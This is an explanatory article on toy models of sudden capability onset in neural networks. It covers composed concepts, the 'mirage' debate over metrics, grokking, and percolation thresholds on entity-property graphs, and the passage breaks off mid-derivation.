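# Toy models of sudden capability gains in neural networks: percolation, composed concepts and hidden capabilities

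## What are these toy models trying to explain?

In research on neural networks, a toy model is a small system that isolates one mechanism and uses data whose rules the researcher knows completely. It may be a small trained network or only a set of equations. Since about 2023, a group of researchers, many of them at Harvard and NTT Research, has used toy models to study sudden onset, which is rapid improvement on a task after a long stretch of little progress.

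Sudden onset is puzzling because a network's overall error usually changes gradually. For language models, the networks behind chatbots, it falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve as training continues or the networks get bigger. Yet some abilities stay near zero for most of that curve and then climb quickly.

### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. At each step of training, the training program runs a small batch of examples through the network, computes the loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs are), and nudges every parameter in the direction that would lower the loss. A language model has to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on a single token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next.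 The loss is 0.69 when *p* = 1/2 and 4.6 when *p* = 1/100. The overall loss is the average over all tokens in the text, including both easy and hard ones.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network from one moment of its training, and a seed is the random number that fixes the starting parameters and often the order of the data. Researchers need many of both to study onset. With only one run, they could easily mistake an effect of the seed for a general rule. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints per run, the last at step 143,000, and ten seeds for each of five model sizes. On a simple task of repeating a sequence, networks of the same size learned the ability at different steps depending on the seed, and some of the smaller ones never did.

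"Scaling" means increasing the size of the network, the amount of data or the computation spent on training. The smooth curve that results is a scaling law, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, write as

$$L(a) = k\,a^{-\alpha} + E$$

where *a* is the quantity that grows, *E* is a floor that the loss approaches, and *k* and *α* are constants fitted to the measurements. If *α* were 0.1, say, a tenfold increase in *a* would remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase would remove a fifth of what was left. Nothing in the formula marks the point at which a model can add. As Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, put the problem, scaling laws give the amount of improvement and leave open which skills a model acquires, and in what order.

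### The observation of 2022

Much of this work grew out of an observation in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and called them emergent. One case was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Models of the GPT-3 family scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then the score jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2·10²² arithmetic operations. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jump came at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. Models of 2026 do such sums routinely, but the sudden jump in scores still needs an explanation.

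A second case shows why people found this unsettling, because extrapolating from smaller models led to the wrong diagnosis. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, but Google's PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had suggested.

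Each point on these graphs is a separate, finished model, so the graphs do not show any one network suddenly learning to add. Wei and colleagues also warned that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look like a jump, which led to a long dispute over metrics.

### Three horizontal axes

Graphs of sudden abilities look much alike even when their horizontal axes show different things. The axis can show how long a single network has trained, how much data was used to train networks of the same design, or the size of networks trained on the same data. Wang and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each.

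| Horizontal axis | What stays fixed | What Wang and colleagues ran |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | The network and its dataset | One model of 1.5 billion parameters, followed through 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | The size of the network | 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter design, on 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | The amount of data | 60 designs of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens each |

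Training time and amount of data are different quantities, although a longer run usually uses more text. When a model trains on a fixed dataset many times over, the number of steps rises while the amount of data stays the same. Most training runs also make smaller updates to the model's weights towards the end, so a model halfway through a long run is not equivalent to one that has finished a run half as long.

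A jump along one axis, such as training time, can also create a jump along another, such as model size. Suppose every network acquires some ability abruptly, larger networks do so after fewer steps, and all runs stop at the same step. Then only networks above a certain size will have the ability when training ends, and a graph of the finished models will show a jump at that size.

Wei and colleagues put training computation on the horizontal axis of their graphs, which depends on both model size and the amount of data. Many model families of that period used the same number of training examples at every size, so the axis mostly reflects model size. But the Chinchilla model used about as much computation as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. Some researchers prefer to use the loss as the horizontal axis. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work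 from 2024 arguing that abilities follow the loss more closely than they follow the parameter count.

The toy studies mostly vary training time and data. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) plots accuracy against epochs, which are complete passes through a fixed set of 5,000 images. A separate experiment in the paper varies the number of images of one kind in the set from none to 300. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) plots accuracy against training steps. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) does the same but generates new data at every step, so the same axis measures both training time and amount of data. Model size is not the main variable in any of the three, so applying their results to the 2022 graphs requires a further argument.

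### The networks, and why the data are invented

Lubana and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the current one, using weights that the network computes from the tokens. The output is a probability for every possible next token.

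Okawa et al. and Park et al. used toy versions of text-conditioned diffusion models, which generate images from written descriptions. During training, the program adds random noise to an image, and the network has to predict that noise from the noisy image and the description. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over many rounds. The toy versions replace the description with a short code, such as 000 for a large red circle, so if the network fails to draw a small blue triangle, the cause can't be a misread sentence.

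In this research, a concept is a property of the data that can vary independently of other properties, such as colour, size or shape. Composition means producing or handling a combination of concepts. A combination that never appeared in the training data is out-of-distribution.

With real data, it is hard to establish that a combination is new. Okawa and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. It could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when asked for pandas in unusual colours, it tinted the background or the lighting instead. They suspect that the training images contained no pandas of other colours, but they cannot confirm this for a collection scraped from the web. When the data are coloured circles and triangles, the experimenter knows exactly which combinations the network was trained on, and can add or remove one and train again.

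Okawa and colleagues compare their approach to neuroscience on mice and fruit flies, and they accept that findings in the toy system are hypotheses that still need to be tested in large models. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a search for the simplest artificial data on which a network still uses facts flexibly, by mechanisms like those of large language models, because this resemblance makes the findings more likely to carry over. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) objects that many artificial datasets are flat sequences and lack the nested structure of language. The objection applies fairly strongly to data built from three binary properties of a circle, but less to the invented language of Lubana and colleagues, which has a grammar.

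### Online learning and grokking

In online learning, a model trains on each example about once. Lubana and colleagues train their models this way. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that most developers of large language models also make approximately one pass through their training text.

Grokking is a different phenomenon that also produces a sudden rise on a graph. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with only 97 numbers. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the other half. The network got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. It had very little success on the test equations until step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. At the batch size they used for most of their runs, a million steps means more than 100,000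 passes through the training equations. The network first memorised its examples and generalised much later. This delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise at all. With larger sets, the training and test accuracy curves stayed closer together.

Lubana and colleagues argue that explanations of grokking that rely on a phase of perfect memorisation are unlikely to explain their results, because online learning has no fixed set to memorise and no real difference between training and test data. Baherwani and colleagues use the training loss to distinguish grokking from what they call abrupt learning. The training loss drops suddenly in abrupt learning, whereas in grokking it has already settled before the test score changes.

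The distinction from grokking is less sharp than this suggests. Okawa and colleagues reuse training examples in their image experiments, and they remark that the late generalisation they observe resembles grokking. Park and colleagues instead distinguish their work from grokking by what they test. Grokking experiments usually test held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples, while theirs test a combination of concepts that was missing from training. There is also some evidence of a similar delay in ordinary language-model training. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports that small models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, reached high accuracy on grammar items that stood in for training examples before they did so on items that stood in for unseen ones. Repeating training data may also become more common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)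 links the interest in grokking to the dwindling supply of good human text.

### Two explanations and a complication

One explanation is that some tasks are composed of several concepts, and a network must get all of them right to succeed. To draw a small blue triangle, for example, it needs the correct size, colour and shape. Okawa and colleagues liken this to a logical AND. The network may learn each concept at a different pace, but it can't complete the task until it has learned the slowest one, so its score can stay low even after much of the necessary learning is done.

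The other explanation borrows from percolation theory, the branch of mathematics and physics that studies when scattered links join into one large cluster. Lubana and colleagues treat each fact in the training data as a link between an entity and a property, such as "man" and "walks". With few links, there are only small, separate clusters. Past a certain density, many clusters merge, and paths of known facts connect a large share of all possible entity-property pairs. They propose that a neural network can then accept a valid pair absent from its training data, because it can infer that the entity and the property belong to the same class.

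Park and colleagues propose that generative models can have hidden capabilities, which ordinary prompts cannot bring out but an intervention on the network's internal activity can. Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence, having an ability, from performance, using it on a given occasion. For example, a bilingual person addressed in one language gives no sign of knowing the other. If Park and colleagues are right, a model may acquire an ability before its scores on ordinary prompts improve.

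### What would count as a successful prediction

The most useful prediction would be when a given network, trained on given data, will start to succeed at the task, for example at around step 8,000. This is also the hardest prediction to make, because the theory would need a value for every constant in it, and the Pythia runs show that changing the random seed can shift the onset or prevent it.

A theory can do without most of those constants if it predicts how the onset shifts when the data change. The percolation argument predicts that if the number of properties quadruples and the number of entities stays the same, the onset will come after twice as many steps. Experimenters can test this directly. Confirming it would be strong evidence for the argument, because a rival explanation would have to predict the same factor of two.

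Matching the shape of the curve is much easier. Okawa and colleagues derive a formula in which the rise comes later and looks sharper as a task requires more concepts, and it resembles the curves of sudden onset. But many processes produce S-shaped curves. Wang and colleagues fit one to each token's loss and say they use it as a convenient description, without claiming that learning follows that equation. A matching shape is weak evidence for a mechanism unless the theory also predicts how the shape should change, for example when a task needs four concepts instead of three.

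## How can several gradually learned concepts add up to a sudden ability?

Okawa and colleagues studied this question using three concepts, and measured each one separately while a network learned to combine them. Each image in their data shows a single circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small, which makes eight kinds of object. They trained the network on four of these and tracked when it began to draw the other four.

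### The concept graph

In the concept graph, the eight kinds are the corners of a cube, and an edge joins any two that differ in exactly one concept. The concept distance between two kinds is the number of concepts in which they differ, which is also the number of edges on the shortest path between them. For a kind missing from the training data, the relevant distance is to the nearest kind that was present.

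The training images showed large red circles and three kinds that each differ from them in one concept: large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. (The paper's own list has a small blue circle in place of the small red one, but the distances it gives are correct only with the red one.) For example, a large red circle and a large red triangle differ only in shape, so the network has the evidence it needs to learn to change shape alone. Of the four missing kinds, the large blue triangle, the small red triangle and the small blue circle are at distance 1 from the nearest training kind, and the small blue triangle is at distance 2.

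Okawa and colleagues scored the drawings with three simple classifiers, called probes, one each for shape, colour and size. The probes made no errors on test images from the original dataset. At every epoch the network drew 50 images of each kind, and its score for a kind was the share of those images that were correct according to all three probes. A network that picked each concept by coin toss would score one in eight.

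### Shape and size came early, blue came late

By epoch 4 the network was drawing roughly the right shapes and sizes, but its colours stayed heavily biased towards red until about epoch 10. It began to produce blue objects at distance 1 around epoch 20 and, quite suddenly, small blue triangles around epoch 40. When Okawa and colleagues added a fourth concept, a black or white background, the network again mastered combinations at distance 1 first, then distance 2, then distance 3. The order also held when they removed the network's attention layers.

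So colour delayed the network's ability to generate a small blue triangle. Okawa and colleagues attribute the delay to blue being the rarer colour in the training data. But three of the four training kinds are red, three are large and three are circles, so if the four kinds were equally common, "small" and "triangle" were as rare as "blue". The network still learned those two early, so rarity can't be the whole reason. Later work by the same group traces the difference in learning speed to how strongly each concept changes the image.

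Okawa and colleagues then scored the same small blue triangles in two ways. The additive score averages the accuracy for shape, size and colour, while the multiplicative score counts an image as correct only if all three are right. Suppose 95% of the images have the right shape, 95% have the right size and 10% have the right colour, with independent errors. The additive score is 67% and the multiplicative score is 9%. If colour accuracy then rises to 95%, the additive score rises to 95% and the multiplicative score to 86%. The multiplicative curve looks like a sudden new ability, although the model had learned two of the three concepts long before.

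From this they drew the hypothesis that the same multiplication partly explains the sudden gains seen in large networks.

The hypothesis explains the long flat stretch better than it explains the speed of the rise. Once the network gets shape and size right nearly every time, the share of fully correct images almost equals the share with the correct colour. The final climb is then only as fast as the learning of colour, and multiplication doesn't explain why the network learned colour quickly when it finally did.

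### Rare examples, a failed repair and real faces

Okawa and colleagues varied the number of training images of one kind. About ten images of large blue circles were enough for the network to learn to change colour, but it needed a certain minimum number of large red triangles before it learned to change shape at all. In both cases, the network needed more examples to draw unseen combinations than to draw the kinds it had trained on.

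They suggest this could help developers keep a model from generating harmful images. Developers usually try to remove every such image from the training data, which is expensive and never quite complete. If there is a critical number of images, getting below it might be enough. The colour result is a reason not to rely on this, since ten images in a dataset of thousands is a very low threshold, and a developer would not know in advance whether a harmful concept behaves like colour or like shape.

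Okawa and colleagues also built a training set in which every small object was a triangle. It contained large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. When they asked the trained network for small circles, red or blue, it drew small triangles. They then tried to correct this by fine-tuning (further training on new data). Adding large blue triangles did not help, even at the original learning rate. Adding small circles had a worse effect, because the new images overwrote what the network had already learned about colour and shape in other combinations.

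*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) returned to the same task and found that the network draws the small circles correctly if its random starting weights are small enough. The misleading data are therefore consistent with both the right rule and the wrong one, and the starting weights partly determine which one the network learns.

Distance on the cube alone does not explain these errors either. Okawa and colleagues also trained models on mirror images of both datasets, made by swapping opposite values throughout, such as large for small. Mirroring leaves every distance on the cube unchanged, yet one mirrored version of the misleading set caused no errors, and one mirrored version of the ordinary set produced the same unwanted triangles. Okawa and colleagues had described concept distance as only a null model, since it treats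 a change of colour and a change of shape as equal steps.

The paper's test on real images used CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the three concepts. The pattern partly carried over. Accuracy generally rose at distance 1 before distance 2, and the model learned the less common gender, male, later. But contrary to the theory, one unseen combination at distance 1 improved before the combinations in the training set did. The paper attributes this to the excess of women in the data. The measurements were also rougher here, because the classifiers were right 96% of the time for gender, 86% for expression and 95% for hair. If their errors are independent, even a flawless generator would score only about 78% on the product of the three accuracies.

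### A formula for the delay

The paper includes a small mathematical model of the same idea. Suppose a task requires *n* separate abilities, and at every step of training the network has a probability *p* of acquiring each ability that it still lacks. The chance that it still lacks a particular ability after *t* steps is (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>, so the chance that it has the ability is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>. If the abilities are independent, the chance that it has all of them is

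$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

To find when *P* reaches some threshold *P*\*, take the *n*th root of both sides, isolate (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>, and take logarithms:

$$t^* = \frac{\ln\left(1-(P^*)^{1/n}\right)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up to a whole step. With *p* = 0.05 and a threshold of one half, a single ability takes about 14 steps. Two abilities take 24, four take 36 and eight take 49. Each doubling of *n* adds between 10 and 14 steps, so the delay grows like the logarithm of *n*.

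Okawa and colleagues point out that the number of things a network can do grows very rapidly if it can combine whatever it has learned. Ten concepts with two values each make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make more than a million. Yet at *p* = 0.05 the network would need only about 13 more steps to acquire twenty abilities than to acquire ten.

### Does multiplication make the rise steeper?

They also write that the curves become much sharper as *n* grows. Whether this is true depends on how the graph is drawn.

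Write *q* for −ln(1 − *p*), so that (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup> = *e*<sup>−*qt*</sup>. The slope of the curve is then

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = n\,q\,e^{-qt}\left(1-e^{-qt}\right)^{n-1}$$

It is steepest when *e*<sup>−*qt*</sup> = 1/*n*, which happens at *t* = (ln *n*)/*q*, and its value there is

$$q\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}$$

For one ability this is *q*. For two it is *q*/2, and as *n* grows it falls towards *q*/*e*, or about 0.37*q*. On an ordinary time axis, then, the steepest part of the curve gets *less* steep as the task requires more abilities. These are the numbers for *p* = 0.05:

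| Abilities needed | Steps to reach 50% | Steepest rise, in percentage points per step | Steps at which *P* passes 10% and 90% | Ratio of those two times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 5.1 | 2 and 45 | 22 |
| 2 | 24 | 2.6 | 7 and 58 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 36 | 2.2 | 16 and 71 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 49 | 2.0 | 27 and 85 | 3.1 |

The climb from 10% to 90% takes 43 steps with one ability and about 58 with eight. Composition adds a flat start and a delay. The eight-ability curve looks sharp because nothing visible happens for the first 20 steps or so, and because the rise is shorter relative to the time before it than it is with one ability. On a logarithmic axis, which shows ratios, the rise does get narrower, because the number of steps grows by a factor of 3 during the climb instead of 22. Graphs of ability against model size or training computation nearly always have such an axis.

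The result also depends on the shape of the individual learning curves. The formula assumes that each ability is most likely to arrive early, with no slow start of its own. If each concept instead follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve and they all improve together, multiplying the curves steepens the rise on a linear axis by at most 47%, however many concepts there are, so multiplication alone can't turn slow learning into a near-vertical jump.

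### Where the formula departs from the experiment

*P* is a probability across many imagined training runs. In any one run of the model, each ability is absent at one step and complete at the next, so the combined ability also appears in a single step. The sudden jump in each run is therefore an assumption, and the curve is smooth because it averages over runs that jump at different times. One can also read 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup> as one network's gradually improving accuracy on one concept. That is closer to what the probes measured, but it is a different process from the one used to derive the formula.

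The assumption that all abilities have the same *p* also matters. Suppose two have *p* = 0.05 and a third has *p* = 0.005. The third reaches 50% after about 139 steps, by which time the other two are above 99.9%, so the product is almost equal to the third ability's value. This fits what happened with colour better than the version with equal probabilities does, but the delay now comes almost entirely from one difficult concept and depends little on the logarithm of *n*.

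The results conflict more seriously with the formula's assumption that concepts are independent. If "make it blue" were a single ability, it would work for every object once the network had acquired it. The network could draw blue objects at distance 1 around epoch 20, and it had learned triangles and small objects by about epoch 4, so under the formula's assumptions it should have drawn small blue triangles around epoch 20 too. It took until about epoch 40. Okawa and colleagues tracked colour accuracy separately for each kind of object and found that the further a kind was from the training data, the later the network could make it blue. The network seems to have learned to apply blue in one context after another, or at least to have needed to learn blue more thoroughly before it could apply it in unfamiliar contexts.

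The formula also assumes that nothing is forgotten, but the fine-tuning experiment shows the opposite. The formula is still useful for illustrating why a network learns a task with many requirements later than it learns the parts. It is of little use for forecasting when a given network will succeed, because *p* has to come from the same curves one wants to predict.

### The objection that the scoring rule creates the jump

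Okawa and colleagues call the additive score deceptive because it suggests smooth progress towards an ability the network does not yet have. In the same year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the same arithmetic in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to argue that the all-or-nothing score is the misleading one. They argued that many of the jumps reported in large language models come from the researchers' choice of metric.

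The argument starts from the smooth scaling law for loss. If a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows, its probability of getting one token right rises smoothly too. If a test gives a point only when all *L* tokens of an answer are right, and errors are independent, the expected score is the single-token probability to the power *L*. An alternative measure is the token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. This is roughly *L* times the error rate per token, so it falls roughly linearly as the single-token probability rises.

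| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 3 are right | Chance that all 10 are right | Expected number wrong out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.349 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.904 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the score on ten-token answers by about 3 percentage points, while an equal step from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts it by 32. A small test can hide the early progress, because a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 would most likely score zero on 100 ten-token problems even though its true accuracy on them is slightly above zero.

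Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring. Performance on the longer answers jumped under exact accuracy but improved gradually under token edit distance. When they generated more test problems, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance on accuracy.

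They then reviewed the published claims for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, both of which give either full marks or none. They also took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA showed an apparent jump and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. They could also create jumps by changing the score. Small image networks that improved smoothly at reconstructing photographs seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the score counted only images with an error below a chosen cut-off.

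"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it does not rule out real ones.

This argument conflicts with Okawa and colleagues less than the rhetoric suggests. Both groups multiply the success rates of the parts, and both expect separate measurements of the parts to show progress before the whole succeeds. They disagree about whether the multiplication comes from the task itself or from the metric used to score it. When the task is to draw a small blue triangle, the multiplication is hard to attribute to the metric, because a small red triangle is a different object.

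### Is partial credit a better measure?

Several replies criticize the alternative metric. Lubana and colleagues take the sum 10 + 11 = 21 and compare the wrong answers 22 and 11. Each has one wrong digit, so both have the same token edit distance, even though 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. (The formula they give for the metric averages the differences between digits, so it yields 0.5 for both answers, not the 1 they state, but the answers still tie.) *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives an example with a larger error, in which the answer 2724 to 4237 + 5487 = 9724 is one token away but off by 7,000.

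The examples show that a continuous metric can be as arbitrary as an abrupt one, but they don't show that numerical closeness would be better. A model that estimates the size of a sum without being able to add would score well on closeness, while a model that adds column by column but makes one mistake in the thousands column would score badly, even though it is nearer to being able to add. A good partial-credit score has to be based on the steps that lead to the answer, which requires some knowledge of how the model reaches it.

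Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper that collected emergent abilities, defended exact scoring in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* because someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants exactly 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit is little help in judging whether the model can add. This is a good reason to care about the jump, but it doesn't explain the mechanism, because users would need a complete answer even if the network learned entirely gradually.

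Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) connects the two positions with the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as they approach one metre. Reasoning is like a row of hurdles, since one wrong step can ruin everything that follows. A coach can measure the height of each jump, but nobody may know the steps of a hard reasoning task until some model has solved it, so the smoothly improving quantity that would have predicted success can be measured only afterwards.

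Wei also argues that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict a larger model's exact score from smaller ones, but at the time of writing Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. A year after the mirage paper, its three researchers and several others helped explain one obstacle in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They found that multiple-choice scores depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 gets the point if the other three options have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, but loses it if one of them has 0.4. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting how probability shifts among the wrong answers, which is harder to extrapolate than overall loss.

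### Jumps that survive a change of metric

The most direct reply is to look for sudden changes in the loss itself. The logarithm turns a product into a sum, so the loss on a ten-token answer is the sum of ten single-token losses and doesn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. If the loss on a task still bends or drops abruptly, the scoring rule can't be the cause.

Wei shows one such case, a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss has a large kink as models grow. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues followed three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training and tested them on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of guessing, until the models' overall loss fell to about 2.2, and then it began to climb. The probability that the models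 gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, started to rise at the same point. Since the climb was gradual once it began, this result supports a threshold more than a sudden jump.

Berti and colleagues also dispute how the original mirage results were plotted. The graph that shows smooth accuracy after extra testing has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look like a steady continuation. They add that the count of suspicious metrics in BIG-Bench relied partly on a very strict cut-off. The emergence score divides the full range of results by the median change between neighbouring model sizes, and only scores above 100 counted. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5. The criticism of the cut-off has limited force, because Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of jumps that Wei had labelled by hand and found nearly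 the same few metrics.

By 2025 and 2026, the dispute was no longer simply about whether sudden jumps were real or illusory. In a survey, Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues that mixed invented biographies into web text. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly with both model size and the share of biographies in the mixture, and both transitions were visible in the loss on held-out text. The survey, since updated, also covers a 2026 study which found that results near a jump can split into two clusters depending on the random seed, even when measured with a continuous score.

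By contrast, Sun and Wang, also in the survey, analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition with size on any of the twelve benchmarks. This helps correct conclusions drawn from a handful of famous models, but it is weaker evidence about any single family. Families trained on different data may jump at different sizes, and pooling them would smooth the curve even if every family jumped.

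*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, gives what is probably the fairest summary of the evidence as of November 2026. The choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all, because researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in internal activity during single training runs. Researchers don't yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump remains after changing the metric, splitting the test by difficulty and changing the prompt, and if researchers find a mechanism behind it inside the network.

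An ability can be composed of separate steps even when its loss drops sharply. For example, naming the capital of the country in which a certain river ends takes two steps of reasoning, though the answer may be a single token. The network has to get both steps right before it can put much probability on that token. This logical AND is part of the computation, so changing the scoring rule doesn't remove it. Okawa and colleagues' formula could apply to such a case, but researchers would need to measure the steps inside the network because the output wouldn't show them separately.

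Even there, they might find nothing abrupt. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, gradually learned to continue repeated sequences. The heads' contributions mostly added up, and the sharp transition appeared only in the total. The ReFORM Reading Group notes in its slides *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026) that mathematics has many examples of this kind. One is the random network, in which links appear one at a time and no single link is special. A group of nodes that are all linked to each other goes from almost certainly absent to almost certainly present within a narrow range of link densities.

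## What is percolation, and where does its threshold come from?

Percolation theory takes its name from the question of whether liquid poured on top of a porous rock can reach the bottom. Suppose each channel in the rock is open with probability *p*, independently of the others. When *p* is small, the open channels form short dead ends. Above a critical value of *p*, called the percolation threshold, some of them join into a cluster that crosses the whole rock. Physicists call this version bond percolation because the links (bonds) exist at random, while the nodes they connect are always present.

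The threshold is easiest to calculate on a network without loops. If every node has *z* neighbours, a node reached through an open link has *z* − 1 other links, of which (*z* − 1)*p* are open on average. If this number is below 1, each step outward reaches fewer new nodes on average and the cluster dies out, but if it is above 1, the cluster can grow forever. The threshold is therefore *p* = 1/(*z* − 1), or one half when every node has three neighbours. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson, 2026) starts from the same formula but uses percolation clusters as its dataset.

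Any two nodes in a random graph can be linked, so the graph has no opposite sides for a cluster to connect. Clusters are instead judged by the share of nodes they contain. A giant component is a connected cluster that contains a fixed share of the nodes however large the graph is. Below the threshold, the largest cluster grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes, so its share shrinks towards zero as the graph grows.

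### Counting two steps at a time

A bipartite graph has two kinds of node, and every link joins a node of one kind to a node of the other. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, by Newman, Strogatz and Watts, uses films and actors as its standard example. In Lubana and colleagues' graph, the nodes are entities and properties, and a link means that the entity and the property appeared together in a sentence the model was trained on.

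Write |E| for the number of entities and |K| for the number of properties, and let each possible link exist with probability *p*. An entity then has |K|*p* properties on average, and each of those properties leads on to about |E|*p* other entities. Two steps from one entity therefore reach, on average,

$$(|K|p)(|E|p)=|E||K|p^2$$

other entities. Each of these reaches the same number again, so in a very large graph the average cluster contains 1 + |E||K|*p*² + (|E||K|*p*²)² + … entities. The sum is finite as long as |E||K|*p*² is below 1. It is 1.3 when *p* is half its critical value, 5.3 at 90% and about 50 at 99%. At the threshold it diverges, which gives

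$$p_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}}$$

There are |E||K| possible links, so at this density the graph has about √(|E||K|) of them. The exact formula has |E| − 1 and |K| − 1 under the square root, because a path that reaches a node by one link has to leave by a different one.

The argument treats the growing cluster as a tree, ignoring loops. This is safe while the cluster is small, because a new link is then very unlikely to lead back into it. Blasiak and Durrett (2005) prove in *Random Oxford Graphs* that the tree approximation gives the right threshold for a closely related bipartite graph, in which every node has at least one link.

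Lubana and colleagues' main experiment has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided evenly among ten separate classes. Each class has 90 entities, 1,800 properties and 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold for each class is √162,000, or about 402 links, which is one pair in 402. All ten classes together need about 4,025 links. A single class containing every entity and property would need the same total, √(900 × 18,000), because dividing it into ten equal classes reduces the threshold for each to a tenth. The total is therefore the same for any number of equal classes.

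With these 402 links, an entity at the threshold has about 4.5 known properties on average, but a property has only 0.22 known entities, and about 80% of the properties have none. The giant component can therefore start to form while most of the class's properties are still unseen.

### Uneven popularity lowers the threshold

The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally likely. In real text some entities are far more common than others, and following a link tends to lead to the common ones, because they have more links to arrive by. Lubana and colleagues give a general formula that allows for this. Let *r*<sub>E</sub> be the average number of other permitted links at an entity reached by following a link, and *r*<sub>K</sub> the same number for a property. If each permitted link exists with probability *p*, the threshold is

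$$p_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{r_E\,r_K}}$$

For either kind of node, *r* is the average of *k*(*k* − 1) divided by the average of *k*, where *k* is a node's number of permitted links. When every pair is permitted, *r*<sub>E</sub> is |K| − 1 and *r*<sub>K</sub> is |E| − 1, as in the exact formula above. If a tenth of the entities have ten times as many links as the rest, the threshold is about 58% of the number of links needed if the links were spread evenly. Anyone applying the square-root formula to natural data would first have to measure how unevenly the links are spread.

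### How large is the giant component?

Let S<sub>E</sub> be the share of entities in the giant component and S<sub>K</sub> the share of properties. An entity is outside it only if none of its links leads to a property inside it. The number of links that do lead there is random, with mean |K|*p*S<sub>K</sub>, and in a large graph the chance that it is zero is exp(−|K|*p*S<sub>K</sub>). The same reasoning works for properties, so

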